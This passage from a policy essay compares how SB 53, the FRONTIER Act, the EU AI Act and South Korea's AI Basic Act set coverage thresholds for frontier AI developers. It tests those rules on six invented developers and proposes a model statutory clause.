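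Blocking works less well for open weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but its weights stayed on Hugging Face, and other companies, including Microsoft, offered the same model on their own servers.

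### Moving duties to hosts

The companies that run the model for local users are much easier to reach than its developer, because they have local customers and often local offices and bank accounts. EU law already shifts responsibility to local companies for ordinary products, since someone injured by a defective product from outside the EU can claim against its importer.

Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may distribute or use its model, but another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider. The developer isn't held responsible for a market it tried to avoid, and the authorities still have a company to regulate. The rule doesn't help with a developer that allows use in the EU but ignores the law.

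A drafter could extend the rule to that situation. If a foreign developer did not comply after a formal notice, hosts above a certain size would have to take over the duties they can perform. Hosts can test the weights for dangerous capabilities, monitor their own services for misuse, report incidents and stop offering the model if it proves too dangerous. A host can do more about misuse than the developer because it sees the requests and can refuse them.

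Hosts cannot take over all of a developer's duties, because they don't know what data the developer used, how it protects its unreleased models or what its staff do with them. If hosts had to certify such things, they would either guess or refuse to host any foreign model. The law should limit hosts' duties to the copies they run.

A size threshold would keep the burden manageable. Suppose two of the apps have 250,000 and 110,000 users, and 40 small ones have 1,000 each. A threshold of 100,000 users would apply to only two companies, which serve 90 percent of the users. If the small apps all rented the model from one cloud company, the law could cover their users too by placing the duty on that company. The hosts could also share the cost of testing, because they would be testing the same weights.

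The strongest objection to placing duties on hosts is that they would bear the consequences of a developer's refusal to comply, while the developer lost nothing. This is partly true, but hosts can choose another model, which gives a developer that wants people to use its work a reason to comply. That reason is weakest for a developer that doesn't care how widely its model spreads. Duties on hosts also don't affect someone who runs the weights on a private machine, so they can reduce the harm from widespread use but cannot replace testing before release.

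## Combining the measures into one rule

Each measure misses some developers that another would catch, so most laws use more than one. How a law combines them can matter as much as the thresholds it sets. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use compute and money, but both impose their heavier duties only on developers with high revenue. An open-weight start-up that has spent $1.3 billion and earns $30 million a year therefore has only light duties under either.

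### Six developers under five tests

The table describes six invented developers. The revenue figures include affiliates' revenue, and the user figures include people who reach a model through other companies' services.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Training compute (FLOP) | AI spending over 36 months | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: advertising group's laboratory, with no sales of its own | $150 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | $12 billion | 400 million |
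| B: laboratory owned by an investment fund | $600 million | 8 × 10²⁴ | $700 million | 60 million |
| C: start-up without a product | None | 2 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | None |
| D: nonprofit | $100 million in grants | 5 × 10²³ | $150 million | 200,000 |
| E: open-weight start-up | $30 million | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion | 5 million |
| F: seller of API access | $5 billion | 10²⁷ | $15 billion | 50 million |

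Over the full 36 months, E earned $45 million and F earned $7 billion. We assume that 60 percent of each developer's users live in the country that applies the user test, and that every developer except C has put its model on the EU market. The spending test is $1 billion over 36 months, as in Ball's draft.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Spending test | AI Act | 25 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
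| A | Large | Very large | Covered | Systemic risk | Covered |
| B | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Ordinary duties | Covered |
| C | Basic duties | Lowest tier | Covered | Not covered before release | Not covered |
| D | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Ordinary duties at most | Not covered |
| E | Basic duties | Lowest tier | Covered | Systemic risk | Not covered |
| F | Large | Very large | Covered | Systemic risk | Covered |

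The tests all give the same result for A and F, which are large by every measure, and none of them puts heavy duties on D. They give different results for B, C and E.

C, the start-up without a product, has trained a frontier model and kept it private. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model. Yet under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, C needs no safety framework because it has no revenue, and it doesn't have to report on the model until deployment. The AI Act doesn't apply until the model reaches the market, under the definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Only the spending test puts real duties on C while it still has the only copy of the weights.

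E, the open-weight start-up, misses the FRONTIER Act's middle tier by $5 million of revenue, but it may soon cross the threshold. Suppose it keeps earning $2.5 million a month, and its first $15 million came in evenly over the first 24 months of the 36-month period. Each new month then adds $2.5 million to the 36-month total and removes $625,000, so the total passes $50 million after three months. If E publishes its weights during those three months, it does so without a framework or an auditor, although it spent more than enough on AI to qualify.

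B's model used 8 percent of the compute set by the American threshold and 80 percent of that set by the European one. Whether the law should cover B depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, B is a borderline case that a regulator might want to look at. If it is to address people's dependence on AI, B is one of the three developers that matter most, and only the user test would cover it.

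The "covered" results for A and F are also less certain than they look. If the advertising group owns A's shares directly, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate, read literally, excludes the group's $150 billion, and A drops to the lowest tier despite spending $12 billion. F reaches most of its users through its customers' apps, so a user test that counts only F's own account holders could fail to cover it.

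### Joining conditions by "and" or "or"

A developer needs to be small on only one measure to escape an "and" test, but on all of them to escape an "or" test.

Suppose two measures each pick out 80 percent of the developers a law should cover and 10 percent of those it should not. If their mistakes are independent, a rule that requires a developer to meet both measures covers 64 percent of the right developers and 1 percent of the wrong ones. A rule that requires at least one covers 96 percent of the right developers and 19 percent of the wrong ones. Requiring both therefore suits duties that would do serious damage if they fell on the wrong company, while requiring at least one suits duties whose burden is small compared with the harm of missing a developer the law should cover.

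In practice, the measures' mistakes are rarely independent. A revenue test misses developers of free models because they all charge nothing, and a rule that requires both revenue and a second condition still misses every one of them.

The way to combine the measures should depend on what each one indicates. Revenue and spending are both signs that a developer can afford to comply, so either should be enough to show that. Compute is a rough sign of a separate matter, whether a model may be dangerous, so a law can reasonably require high compute as well as high revenue or high spending. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) follows this pattern by requiring enough users and either high turnover or a high market value.

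The FRONTIER Act instead requires both signs of wealth, so its middle tier does not cover C and E. If Congress only changed "and" to "or", the low revenue threshold would make a frontier developer with $60 million in revenue and $200 million in AI spending over three years count as large. To avoid this, Congress would also need to raise the revenue threshold, perhaps to SB 53's $500 million a year.

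### South Korea's three alternatives

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on January 22, 2026. A foreign AI company with no address or office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three tests, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
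- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

A company of any size must also appoint a representative if the government has fined it for disobeying an order under the Act. This addition is useful because it depends on what the company did and requires no measurement.

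Suppose all six developers serve South Korea from abroad. F needs a representative because of its revenue. So does E, if at least $6.6 million of its $30 million comes from AI services. A has no sales of its own, but it would need one once it averaged a million Korean users a day, even if its parent's revenue didn't count. C and D meet none of the three tests. The user test allows the rule to cover free services, though it has the usual gap for open weights if people who run downloaded copies don't count as the developer's users.

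The representative's job is modest. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the representative helps the company submit safety results and carry out its duties for "high-impact" AI, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. The maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government is generally not investigating or fining anyone during a grace period of at least a year.

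South Korea imposes its heavier duties only when a model meets three conditions. The developer must report on how it manages risks if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. The first condition is a number, but the other two call for judgment, so a developer whose model meets the first can't tell from compute alone whether the duties apply.

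ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls the revenue and user thresholds arbitrary and would remove them. The think tank wants stricter oversight only for high-impact systems, whether the provider is Korean or foreign. This is a reasonable principle for safety duties, since a small company's loan software can be as unfair as a large one's. It is less convincing for the duty to appoint a representative, whose main use is to give officials someone to contact, because they may need that contact to find out whether a foreign company's system is high-impact.

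### Matching tiers and periods to duties

Tiers make a threshold less abrupt, because a developer that crosses it gains some duties instead of all of them. But if every tier uses the same measure, a developer that the measure misses stays in the lowest tier however large it grows. Under SB 53, C could spend $20 billion and still have only the basic duties.

A law works better if it bases each duty on a measure that fits the duty and that the developer knows in time to comply. Developers know their compute and spending before release, so these measures suit duties to test the model and protect its weights. The number of users suits duties that can start later, such as explaining how the model should behave or reporting outages.

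The measures should also cover different periods. User numbers fluctuate, so an average over several months is sensible. A laboratory may buy most of its chips in one year, so a three-year total measures spending more fairly. The compute used in a finished training run doesn't change, so it needs no averaging.

How often officials check the figures can matter more than the length of the period. South Korea's test counts users only at the end of each year. If a foreign company launches a free chatbot in January and has three million Korean users a day by February, the test can't apply to it until the following January. A monthly check like the FRONTIER Act's would avoid most of that delay.

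### Requiring developers to notify

Officials don't know most of the numbers that a coverage test uses, so the developer has to report them. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider's notice must include information showing that its model meets the condition for systemic risk. If a provider doesn't send a notice and the Commission learns of the model some other way, it can still designate the model as having systemic risk. The Commission must also publish a list of these models.

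The FRONTIER Act would require only large developers to register, by filing a statement with the Commerce Department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. They could pay $10,000 for each day without one, according to the text of the U.S. House bill. The department would publish a list of the developers that had filed. If E were missing from the list, nobody could tell whether it was too small to have to register or had ignored the law.

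Requiring every developer above the compute threshold to file a notice would solve this. The developer could use a single form to report its compute, spending and revenue, and the tier it thinks it belongs to. The regulator could then question E's arithmetic. SB 53 requires no such notice, so California has to work out for itself which developers are large.

### Presumption and rebuttal

A presumption treats a developer above the threshold as covered unless it proves otherwise. This keeps the rule simple for most developers and lets unusual ones seek an exemption. Both the DMA and the AI Act include such a presumption, in nearly the same words. Under the AI Act, a provider can argue in its notice that, "exceptionally", its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model counts as having systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline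 for the Commission's answer.

The DMA shows how this works in practice. In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies as gatekeepers for 22 services. It postponed a decision on four other services, Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and later accepted the companies' arguments against designating them, as Wolters Kluwer reports. The social network X also met the numerical thresholds. It notified the Commission in March 2024 and argued that it was not an important route for businesses to reach consumers. The Commission agreed more than seven months later, in October, according to Agence Europe's *EU finally decides not to designate X as 'gatekeeper' under DMA*.

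TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was less successful. The Commission designated it in September 2023, and the EU's General Court dismissed its challenge the next year. Its appeal is partly about how strong a company's arguments against the presumption must be. The DMA requires them to "manifestly" call it into question (Lexxion, *Rebutting the gatekeeper status*). At a hearing in May 2026, ByteDance told the Court of Justice that it only had to cast doubt on the presumption, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*).

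The stricter standard is right for open weights. A regulator that wrongly exempts a social network can reverse the decision a year later with little harm done, but if it wrongly exempts E, the weights will already be on thousands of computers by then. E also has the best evidence about its model, so it makes sense for E to bear the burden of proof. E's duties should continue while the regulator considers its arguments. Otherwise E could file a weak argument and publish the weights the next day, before the regulator could reject it.

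A law should also limit the grounds for rebuttal. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, notes that companies cannot escape the DMA with arguments about market definition or economic efficiency. An AI law could similarly rule out arguments about price, revenue and license terms, so E could not avoid coverage by arguing that its model is free. E could still use test results to argue that its model can't help anyone build a weapon.

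### Designating developers below the threshold

A power to designate does the opposite of a rebuttal by bringing in developers who fall outside the numerical criteria. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the AI Act includes this power to complement the compute threshold, for models whose capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The second is that the Commission decides the model is equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including test results, how independently the model can act, which tools it can use, and what kind of data it handles,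 such as biological sequences. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

The AI Act could cover B in this way. Its 60 million users and its compute, which is just below the threshold, would both support designation, though a weak test result would count against designation.

Designation can be slow. On November 18, 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the DMA, although neither met the numerical thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It designated both on December 8, 2026, after considering their size, the cost of switching to another provider and their investments in AI (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets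 Act*). The companies have six months to comply, so the process will take almost 19 months.

The delay does limited harm in that case, because the companies will still control their cloud services in June 2027. But a developer that publishes its model's weights in the first month of an investigation cannot withdraw them when the investigation ends. Designation under an AI law therefore needs a short deadline, and officials need to hear about borderline models before release.

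The workload should be manageable at first. *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* (Bostoen and Monti, 2025) reviews the first 34 decisions under the DMA, and forecasters expect about that many models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define large developers only by numerical thresholds. This gives companies certainty, but officials can't do anything about a developer just below one, even if they know its model is dangerous.

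### Who can change the thresholds

Any number in an AI law will go out of date, and the laws differ in who may correct it.

| Law | Who can change the thresholds | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The Legislature, which receives yearly recommendations | Up or down | Whenever it passes a new act |
| AI Act | The European Commission, through a delegated act | Up or down | When necessary to reflect the state of the art |
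| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary in the Commerce Department | Up only | Review at least every two years, then at least 180 days' notice |

SB 53, in the text archived by AGORA, requires California's Department of Technology to follow any federal definition in its recommendations, as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without blocking the state laws, this could move California toward that bill's revenue condition. The department could also recommend a spending test, which would fit SB 53's aim of covering "well-resourced" developers better than revenue does. Either change would require the Legislature to act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June 2026 federal draft has a similar system, with yearly recommendations from the director of CAISI starting by January 1, 2028.

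A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states block it, so it is much faster than new legislation. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the 10²⁵ threshold, add tests and other indicators of a model's capabilities, and revise the list of factors for designation.

The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of more efficient algorithms and chips. But the under secretary may only raise thresholds, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the one for compute. If efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, then after the two years between reviews a developer could match E's model with about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.5 × 10²⁶, and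 the under secretary would have no way to cover that developer.

One argument for raising thresholds is that a law meant for a handful of exceptional models should not end up covering hundreds, many of them harmless. Maldonado makes this argument in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, noting that no model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ when the Biden administration first used that threshold in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and more than 200 models could have done so by 2030.

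The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time has to rise as the field advances, but one meant to cover models that can cause a catastrophe has to fall, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer when 200 others can do the same. Better defenses might eventually make some of these models less dangerous, but the law should then exempt them based on evidence of that, not because there are many of them. The under secretary's instructions describe the aim of covering dangerous models, while the power to raise thresholds only helps the law keep up with the most advanced ones.

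Maldonado would have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. This would identify dangerous models more accurately than compute does. But a developer can't test a model before training it, so capability tests are more useful for rebuttal and designation, where somebody is already examining a particular model, than for the first filter.

### A model clause

The following clause combines these choices. It assumes that the law defines affiliates to include direct owners, as SB 53 does.

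1. *Frontier developer.* A person is a frontier developer if it and its affiliates have used, or have started a training run that will use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model. The count includes every stage of training, the writing of synthetic data, and the training of any teacher model by the same group.
2. *Large developer.* The regulator presumes that a frontier developer is large if, on the first day of any month, the developer and its affiliates (a) have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the preceding 36 months, in any country, or (b) have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding 12 months. Computing counts at its market price, whoever paid for it.
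3. *Timing.* A large developer must publish its safety framework within 90 days, and always before it releases a frontier model.
4. *Widely used developer.* A developer is widely used if an average of at least 25 million people in the country use its models each month over six months, on any company's service. Large hosts must report their users to the regulator. The developer's duties start 120 days after the regulator tells it the total.
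5. *Notice.* Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the regulator within two weeks of learning that the model will cross that threshold, and at least 60 days before releasing it. The notice must give the developer's compute, spending and revenue.
6. *Rebuttal.* A large developer may show that none of its models poses a catastrophic risk. Price, revenue and license terms are not grounds. Its duties continue until the regulator agrees.
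7. *Designation.* The regulator may designate a developer as large if one of its models is as dangerous as those the law is meant to cover. It must decide within 60 days of opening a case, and may order the developer to delay the release until then.
8. *Updating.* The regulator must review every threshold each year, and may raise it to at most double or lower it to no less than half, with 180 days' notice. The legislature may block the change.

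Paragraph 2 resembles Anthropic's 2026 proposal, which also accepts either revenue or spending. But Anthropic's spending test requires more than $1 billion in a single year. C has spent an average of $667 million a year and E $433 million, so both could fall outside that test, while a total over 36 months includes them.

Paragraph 5 uses the EU's compute threshold, which many developers have to check anyway. It lets officials learn about models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations in time to use paragraph 7. A developer in this range only has to fill in a form and wait, unless the regulator opens a case.

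### The same six developers under the clause

| Developer | Frontier developer? | Large? | Widely used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advertising group's laboratory | Yes | Yes, by spending and revenue | Yes, 240 million local users |
| B: fund-owned laboratory | No | No | Yes, 36 million |
| C: start-up without a product | Yes | Yes, by spending | No |
| D: nonprofit | No | No | No |
| E: open-weight start-up | Yes | Yes, by spending | No, 3 million |
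| F: seller of API access | Yes | Yes, by spending and revenue | Yes, 30 million |

Whether A counts as large no longer depends on its parent's revenue. If the advertising group gave away its shares in A to escape the law, A's own $12 billion of spending would still make it large. C needs a framework while its model is still private, and the framework can cover theft and internal use. B has to explain how its model should behave, but it doesn't have to hire an auditor for catastrophic risks that its model probably doesn't pose.

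The clause is hardest on E, a start-up. If a framework costs $2 million a year, that is less than half a percent of what E spends on AI in an average year, though almost 7 percent of its revenue. E's investors are already paying for everything else and can pay for this too.

D has no duties, but a large enough donation of computing would change that. Suppose a cloud company gives D computing worth $1.1 billion, and D uses it to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model would make D a frontier developer, and the donated computing, counted at its market price, would make it a large one. If the rule counted only D's own payments, D's total would still be $150 million.

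Other changes could make the clause ineffective. F's status as a widely used developer depends on its customers' reports, so if most of its 30 million local users were spread over thousands of apps too small to have to report, F's count could fall below 25 million. F would still be large, but B might avoid coverage altogether in the same way. The regulator could lower the size at which hosts have to report, but this would mean more paperwork for small companies.

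E could also try to stay small by stopping its spending at $990 million and publishing a slightly weaker model. It would still have to give notice, because its compute would be far above 10²⁵, and the regulator could designate it if the model looked dangerous.

The harder case is a developer that trains a dangerous model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, as much as B used, and has few users. It doesn't have to notify anyone, so officials may first hear of the model when the weights are already public. Lowering the notice threshold to 10²⁴ would cover this developer, but it would also cover many more, most of them harmless. If algorithms keep improving at the present rate, the regulator will eventually have to accept that trade-off. Paragraph 8 lets the regulator halve a threshold each year, which is slightly too slow to keep up with efficiency that doubles every nine months.
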